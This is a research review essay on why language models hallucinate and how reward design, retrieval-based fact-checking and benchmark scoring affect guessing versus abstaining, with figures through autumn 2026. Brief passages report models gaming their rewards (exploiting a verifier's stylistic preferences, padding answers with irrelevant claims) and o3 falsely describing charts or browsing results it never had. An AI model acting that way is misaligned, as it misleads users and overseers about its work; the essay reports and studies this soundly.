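In October 2025, Tong Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published a reward that encourages a model to say "I don't know", which Meta's reward never did. An answer scores 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores 1. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way cut its wrong answers to short questions by more than half, and the model was no less accurate when it had to guess.

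A month earlier, OpenAI researchers had published a theory which predicts that giving models credit for abstaining will reduce hallucination. The theory is also an alternative to the rater-limit hypothesis, because it attributes hallucination to how graders score answers, even when they can check every fact.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues argue that hallucination starts in pre-training, even when the training text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the pre-trained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

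Further training could teach the model to decline such questions, and the second half of the argument concerns why it often doesn't. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when p > L / (1 + L).

With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 50%, 75% and 90%. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a grader should set the penalty at t / (1 − t). Giving partial credit of t for abstaining and nothing for an error has the same effect.

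Setting d to 1 in the toy calculation, which makes the checker perfect, gives the same threshold, c / (1 + c). The graders in Kalai's argument have an answer key and catch every mistake, but guessing still raises the expected score because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's team examined give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, where the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

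### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai's team argue that benchmarks' incentive to guess affects training indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but they did not train two models under different scoring rules to test it, and Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The multiple-choice experiment by Kang's team is better evidence that scoring can matter, because their model guessed or abstained depending on the score for abstaining.

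*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which may score confident, detailed answers above accurate ones. Here the scoring explanation and the rater-limit hypothesis start to overlap. A rater may prefer a confident falsehood because the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer, or because the rater believes the falsehood.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a theory that depends on the evaluator's inability to check answers. One AI system has access to the truth and another doesn't, and the evaluator can't always tell which is which. The uninformed system makes up answers to be chosen. In the basic version, these answers have the same overall distribution as true ones, so the evaluator can't identify them by their general pattern. A harsher penalty for falsehoods would have little effect when nobody can identify them.

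Another objection is commercial. Wei Xing, a university lecturer, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users want a confident answer to any question, and that having a model assess its own certainty takes more computation. Hosking's team found that refusing to answer lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any other fault, which is consistent with the first point. But Xing's objection concerns what companies will choose to do, and doesn't count against the claim that penalties reduce guessing.

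Others object that hallucination is unavoidable however graders score it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some input. Kalai's team reply that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be nearly useless, so the practical question is how many answers a model has to withhold.

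A revised version of the work appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It adds an experiment with four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, a version of the method improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

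The same experiment shows the limits of changing the rule without changing the model. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking and would have done better by declining every question. Even with the penalty stated, they overestimated their chances of being right, which training may be able to correct.

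### One contradiction fails the whole answer

Kalai's framework treats a biography with one false claim and a biography with ten as equally wrong. Chen's reward does the same, but it counts only false claims that the documents contradict.

The researchers took their training questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. To avoid searching the web during training, they searched Google beforehand, using each question's existing WildChat answer as the query. They saved up to ten pages per question and discarded questions with fewer than three. During training, a word-matching program picked the eight passages from the saved pages that best matched the model's new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then read the answer and the passages and looked for contradictions. This was two to four times as fast as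 checking with VeriScore, the fact-checker in Meta's experiment, because Qwen3-32B did not split the answer into claims.

Saving pages in advance also limits what the verifier can catch. The pages cover what the original answer discussed, so they may not mention a detail that the new model invents.

If each of an answer's n claims had probability a of being true, errors were independent, and the verifier caught every false claim, the answer would pass with probability aⁿ.

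| Accuracy per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, a 20-claim answer passes about 36% of the time. Adding a claim with a probability q of being true multiplies the chance of passing by q, so an extra claim can never raise that chance. Meta's precision score, by contrast, rewards an extra claim that is likely enough to be supported.

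In practice the verifier misses many falsehoods, because it fails an answer only when a passage contradicts it, not when a claim lacks support. Song's team found that search results are often inconclusive and seldom contradict a claim outright. Full web pages should reveal more contradictions than search extracts, but an invented detail about an obscure person will often still pass. In the toy calculation, this reward has a low catch rate and a very high penalty, since an answer loses its entire score for one caught error.

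As in Meta's experiment, training takes several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If 36% of the answers pass, a passing answer gets +1.33 and a failing one gets −0.75. If all of them pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

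### Why the model does not just stay silent

Under this reward alone, a model that never said anything would always pass, because an empty answer contradicts nothing. The main safeguard is the same β-weighted penalty for drift used to train InstructGPT. It is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The ideal solution to this objective multiplies the odds of a passing answer against a failing one by e^(1/β) but leaves the relative odds of any two passing answers unchanged. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 70% of the time, and declines 10% of the time. Eliminating only the wrong answers would leave it correct two-thirds of the time and declining one-third. A real model can't do this on new questions because it can't always distinguish its wrong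 answers from its correct ones, and when it can't, declining is the safe way to pass.

If the penalty is too weak, the model learns to write short, uninformative answers. Chen's team saw this when they tested β = 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented it. Yet they report using 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for a 4-billion-parameter one, so perhaps they ran the test on the smaller model.

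They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. Their finding that models kept their general ability is less surprising because they selected for it using the same tests. The score on AlpacaEval, which measures helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, and the average over ten tests rose from 61.6 to 62.2.

### Fewer errors with the same knowledge

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B answering without search. For long answers, the figures are the percentage of claims that a separate fact-checker found unsupported. For short questions, they are the percentage of all questions that the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to say "I don't know".

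| Training | Biographies | All long answers | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| DPO, more factual answers preferred | 66.9 | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge without retrieval | 80.4 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 51.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail | 45.8 | 37.5 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues report in their introduction that long-form results improved from 76.2% to 45.8%, but those figures are for biographies alone. The average over their two long-form tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

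These tests were stricter than the training reward because they counted a claim as wrong if the evidence didn't support it, even if nothing contradicted it. The model had apparently learned a more general caution than the reward required. The tests also used different language models from the verifier, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

The short questions came from PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The correct and declined percentages below are calculated from the published error rates and the accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

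| Outcome | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Correct when forced to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

The model avoided about 18 wrong answers for every correct answer it gave up on PopQA, and about five on GPQA. On Natural Questions, GopherCite's cut-off removed more good answers than bad ones, though there were far fewer bad ones to remove.

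The last row is the most informative because it shows that the model's forced guesses barely changed. They should have improved if training had taught the model new facts, and got worse if training had damaged its knowledge. Training therefore mostly changed what the model chose to say. Gains on some questions could have offset losses on others, but probably not enough to explain a fall of 44 points in wrong answers.

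Biographies show the same pattern. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The original model must therefore have had some usable signal of which claims were doubtful, which its earlier training had not taught it to use.

### A judge that looked nothing up

The third row of the results table gives a comparison close to the one missing from Meta's experiment. The judge was a language model that rated each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10 without retrieving evidence. Training against this judge made long answers less accurate and short ones only slightly more accurate. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by just 0.1.

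All three reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model and used the same algorithm, so the comparison supports the idea that feedback without fact-checking fails to discourage hallucination. But the judging criteria also differed. The judge may have missed the error in the example, or detected it but given more weight to detail. Asking the same verifier for a pass-or-fail verdict without the documents would have distinguished between these explanations, but none of the published variations did that.

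The variations show that good evidence is not enough. When the verifier saw the same kind of evidence but rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. When the reward was the percentage of claims that nothing contradicted, the model added true but less relevant statements, as Meta's model had. Chen's team conclude that judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit both matter.

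The comparison with VeriScore also partly supports Kalai's argument. Both rewards use retrieved evidence, but an answer with no claims scores zero on VeriScore's precision measure and receives the full pass-or-fail reward. The pass-or-fail model made far fewer errors on short questions, where abstaining matters most. However, the VeriScore model must also have declined many questions, because it got only 43.6% of PopQA questions wrong and could answer only about 20% correctly when forced to guess. Caution learned on long answers may carry over to short ones even when the reward gives no credit for abstaining.

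### Checking facts before training starts

Even a fast fact-checker slows reinforcement learning, and two other methods avoid searches during training altogether. Both still rely on fact-checks done beforehand.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2025 method from Baidu, first identifies what a model can already say correctly. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist for that question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to predict whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns credit for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the small model predicts are true.

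Preparation took 20 hours. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore, so the time saved would make up for the preparation after about 78 steps.

The Baidu team also tested two rewards that use no outside facts at any stage. P(True) is the probability the model itself assigns to a claim being true, and Intuitor rewards the model's confidence in its own output. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, starting from either the raw pre-trained model or a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Recall measures supported claims against a target of 64 per answer on the LongFact benchmark.

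| Starting point and reward | Outside facts | Factual precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | | 46.8% | 0.61 |
| P(True) | None | 52.0% | 0.23 |
| FActScore | During training | 54.8% | 0.63 |
| Knowledge-level consistency | Before training | 61.2% | 0.78 |
| Imitation-trained model | | 48.7% | 0.40 |
| Intuitor | None | 52.7% | 0.40 |
| FActScore | During training | 57.6% | 0.41 |
| Knowledge-level consistency | Before training | 55.7% | 0.67 |

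Rewards that used no outside facts achieved 45% to 65% of FActScore's precision gain, though P(True) removed most of the detail. Knowledge-level consistency gave the best recall from both starting points, but FActScore gave higher precision when training began from the imitation-trained model. Recall is higher partly because the checklist rewards a model for including facts it might otherwise leave out. When the researchers kept only the small model's truth score, precision on biographies reached 69.6%, but recall on another benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

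Luo, Peng and colleagues proposed calibration-aware generation, which uses no reward for factual accuracy, in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026). They used VeriScore to label each step of a reasoning model's chain of thought as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. They then trained the model to reproduce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. When answering, the trained model labels its own reasoning without search.

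The cut-off for counting a step as reliable follows the same logic as Kalai's threshold. If including a true step gains u₁ and including a false one loses u₂, the model should include a step when its chance of being true is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). In tests, the cut-off worked best when it required 40% to 50% of a step's claims to be supported. A stricter cut-off discarded too much useful information.

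### A head-to-head comparison

Luo's team retrained Qwen3-8B with each of the two reinforcement-learning rewards and compared the results with their own method on five sets of long-form questions. Helpfulness is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the number expected, capped at 100%. The combined score balances helpfulness against precision. In the last row, a larger model trained with the same method also guides the smaller one.

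| Training | Precision | Helpfulness | Combined | Precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 30.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 29.7 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 29.6 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| The same, with a larger model's guidance | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 44.0 |

The pass-or-fail reward did almost nothing in this comparison. In Chen's experiment it raised precision on biographies by 30 points, but here precision fell by one point. This is weak evidence that the reward doesn't work, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and the training questions also differed. But it suggests that the original result depends on details of the training, so the 30-point gain may not be typical.

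The combined score also has the flaw that Kalai's team criticize. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, so "I don't know" scores no better than a page of falsehoods. Methods that teach a model to abstain therefore look bad, reducing Qwen3-8B's combined score from 65.6 to 30.2. This flaw is unlikely to explain the pass-or-fail result on biographies, where helpfulness stayed about the same.

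Calibration-aware generation shortened Qwen3-8B's final answers by 63% but its reasoning by only 12%. The model still explores nearly as many possibilities but says much less about them in its final answer. When the researchers relabelled unreliable steps as reliable, the answers got longer, which suggests that the labels influence what the model includes.

### How much outside checking a model needs

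The P(True) and Intuitor results, like the reference-free labels of 2023, support up to a point the idea that a model's own signs of uncertainty can replace looking facts up. But these signs can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found that techniques for detecting hallucinations detect whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, so a reward for consistency would reinforce it.

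Outside facts can correct this, at least for the kinds of error that appear in the checked examples. For instance, the small truth model in Baidu's method learned from claims that were refuted by Wikipedia, including any that the original model had stated confidently. It seems to be enough to check a sample of a model's claims and let it learn which ones tend to fail. For the rater-limit hypothesis, this means accurate checking can help even when it covers only a small part of training.

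It also makes human checking more affordable. Luo's team used 5,000 questions for the main stage of training. At the rates for checking biographies, people could check 5,000 answers in 750 hours for about $20,000, though checking the reasoning too would cost more.

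## Error rates of deployed assistants with and without search

Most of the training experiments so far used small models, and the researchers fully described the rewards they used. Outsiders can measure the errors of commercial assistants but usually know little about how they were trained. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show that errors fell sharply both with and without web search. Independent tests from autumn 2026 show that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer.

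### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5

In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the models it released that August, OpenAI says its factuality training aimed to teach the models to browse well for current information and to reduce hallucination when they answer from memory. It included the second aim because many businesses build on its models without giving them a browser. Where it states these aims, OpenAI does not describe the training method, including what supplied the reward, whether raters saw evidence, and how an answer of "I don't know" scored.

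OpenAI measured the results with a language model that had web access and checked answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for errors. People independently judged the claims this grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. If the grader was right in every disagreement, the people were right at most 75% of the time, about as often as DeepMind's unassisted crowdworkers. The people judged only the claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal errors in claims it had skipped.

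By 2025 OpenAI believed it had a program that found factual errors better than its human checkers. It is unknown whether OpenAI also used the program in training.

The system card's chart of typical conversations, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, compares the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o.

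| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking's answers each contained about half a correct claim fewer and 0.8 fewer incorrect claims on average. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, whose answers contained 0.9 fewer correct claims and about 0.4 fewer incorrect ones. Some of gpt-5-main's improvement may come from saying less, although the share of its answers with a major error nearly halved.

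### The same models with browsing switched off

All the models in that chart could search. To measure the effect of search, OpenAI ran most of its models with and without a browser on questions from LongFact and on requests for biographies of notable people. The older o3 model listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the question, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. Counting only relevant claims should prevent a model from lowering its error rate by adding true but irrelevant ones, as Meta's model did.

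The error rates below come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The LongFact columns cover its questions about specific people, places and things.

| Model | LongFact, browsing on | LongFact, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | Biographies, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
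| o4-mini | 4.1% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | | 1.1% | | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | | 1.3% | | 6.9% |

On biographies, search reduced o3's error rate by 76% and gpt-5-thinking's by 73%. Replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking reduced the error rate by 85% without search and 82% with it. Each change therefore had about the same proportional effect with or without the other, and gpt-5-thinking without search had a lower error rate than o3 with search. Search mattered less on LongFact, where even o3 got most of its facts right from memory.

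Better knowledge probably doesn't explain much of the gain between models, since gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access and o3 answered 54%. The newer model seems to have become more selective about what it included in long answers, like the small Qwen model trained on the pass-or-fail reward. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its error rate on biographies was the same as gpt-5-thinking's. It probably left out more of what it didn't know, but the charts don't show how many claims each biography contained.

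OpenAI's claim that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 is accurate, but o3 is a flattering comparison. GPT-4o, an older model without o3's reasoning training, had an error rate of 5.6% on biographies written from memory, and the model that replaced it did slightly worse. GPT-5's training may therefore have partly reversed an increase in hallucination caused by reasoning training, an effect other researchers had also found.

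The absolute rates also need some caution. If OpenAI counted only the claims that o3 marked false, its figures would be much lower than VeriScore's, which include unsupported claims. A model can also do well on biographies of notable people but badly on more obscure material. GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong in a test of literature reviews that the AI researcher Akari Asai described in an article carried by Human Progress. That was half GPT-4o's rate, but far above GPT-5's error rate on biographies.

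### Guessing on short questions

A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, but when asked a short question, it can only answer or decline. The next table gives OpenAI's SimpleQA results without web access. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessed, when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
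| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

OpenAI released the two GPT-5 models at the same time and could presumably check facts equally well when training each. Yet when the larger model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 89% of the time, compared with 33% for the smaller one. OpenAI may have rewarded abstention differently, or gaps in the smaller model's knowledge may have been easier for it to detect. A larger model is more likely to have partly learned an answer and to rely on it.

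OpenAI disclosed more about a related problem, in which a model claims to have done something impossible. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that could not be finished because of a missing file, a broken browser or some other obstacle, and rewarded it for admitting this. When the researchers removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

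A rater could have noticed immediately, without expertise or a search engine, that o3 was describing a chart that wasn't there. Raters' inability to check facts is therefore an unlikely cause of this failure. Perhaps raters never saw such cases, or the scoring gave no credit for admitting that the chart was missing.

But the tests closely resembled the new training tasks, and the improvement carried over only weakly to other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing details or false premises, gpt-5-thinking correctly abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

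### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

OpenAI chose its own questions and graders, so its figures can't be compared directly with another company's. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks models from many developers the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual recall, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy.

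The models have no search or other tools. The instructions tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four categories, the test produces three results:

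- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50% (20 of 40), while 25% of the answers it gives are wrong (20 of 80). Its net score is 40 (60 minus 20).

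A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

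### The figures for autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading models knew much more, but they still differed widely in how often they guessed. The figures in the table come from three Artificial Analysis pages. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini models, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives those for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives those for Claude Fable 5.2. Effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

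| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | between about 65% and 79% | 59% | 12 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | 2 |

The approximate figures are inferences. Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy follow from their net scores of 67 and 48. Artificial Analysis announced only that GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second to Fable's, which places it between Fable's and Opus's. Both Gemini models were available only to selected users when the firm published their results.

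The model with the lowest hallucination rate may not be the most useful. Fable gave 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon and about seven more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. Opus compares less well with Carbon, since it gave about seven more correct answers per 100 questions but 13 more wrong ones.

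Hallucination rates also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's rate fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on higher accuracy for their scores. A year later, Anthropic's best model leads on accuracy and guesses about as readily as OpenAI's.

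### Can fact-checking ability explain the spread?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can all afford the kind of automated fact-checking that university researchers have used. If difficulty checking facts were the main obstacle to reducing hallucination, their models would probably have more similar hallucination rates. The rates range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that the companies also made different choices about how much to reward models for declining to answer.

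This inference is stronger because the questions are short and have known answers. Such answers are the easiest to check, since a program can compare each one with the key. Artificial Analysis generated thousands of these questions automatically, and a developer could do the same for training. The judge would then catch nearly every error, and the developer would mainly have to decide how to score "I don't know". This argument doesn't apply to long answers, which take much more work to check.

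This is not a controlled comparison. The test results don't describe the rewards each company used, so a lower rate could reflect better checking, more credit for abstaining, or both. The models also differ in size, training data and how closely they follow the instruction to abstain. Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates are based on different sets of questions. Fable failed on 21 questions in every 100 and Argon on 52, and Fable's failures are probably harder to recognise as gaps in its knowledge than many of Argon's.

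Reasoning effort alone can change the error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, with the same training. Perhaps more reasoning makes the model more likely to accept an answer it would otherwise have doubted.

Hallucination rates also depend on the choice of questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Argon. A month later, the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were public, corrected others and added new ones. Argon's rate on the revised test was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. A difference of ten points between two models may therefore mean little, but a difference of 40 or 50 points is hard to attribute to the questions.

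Developers now also have a small incentive to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% and, separately, avoiding hallucination at 5% in the latest version of its overall ranking. For a model that scores 50% on both measures, a guess raises the combined score only if it has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.
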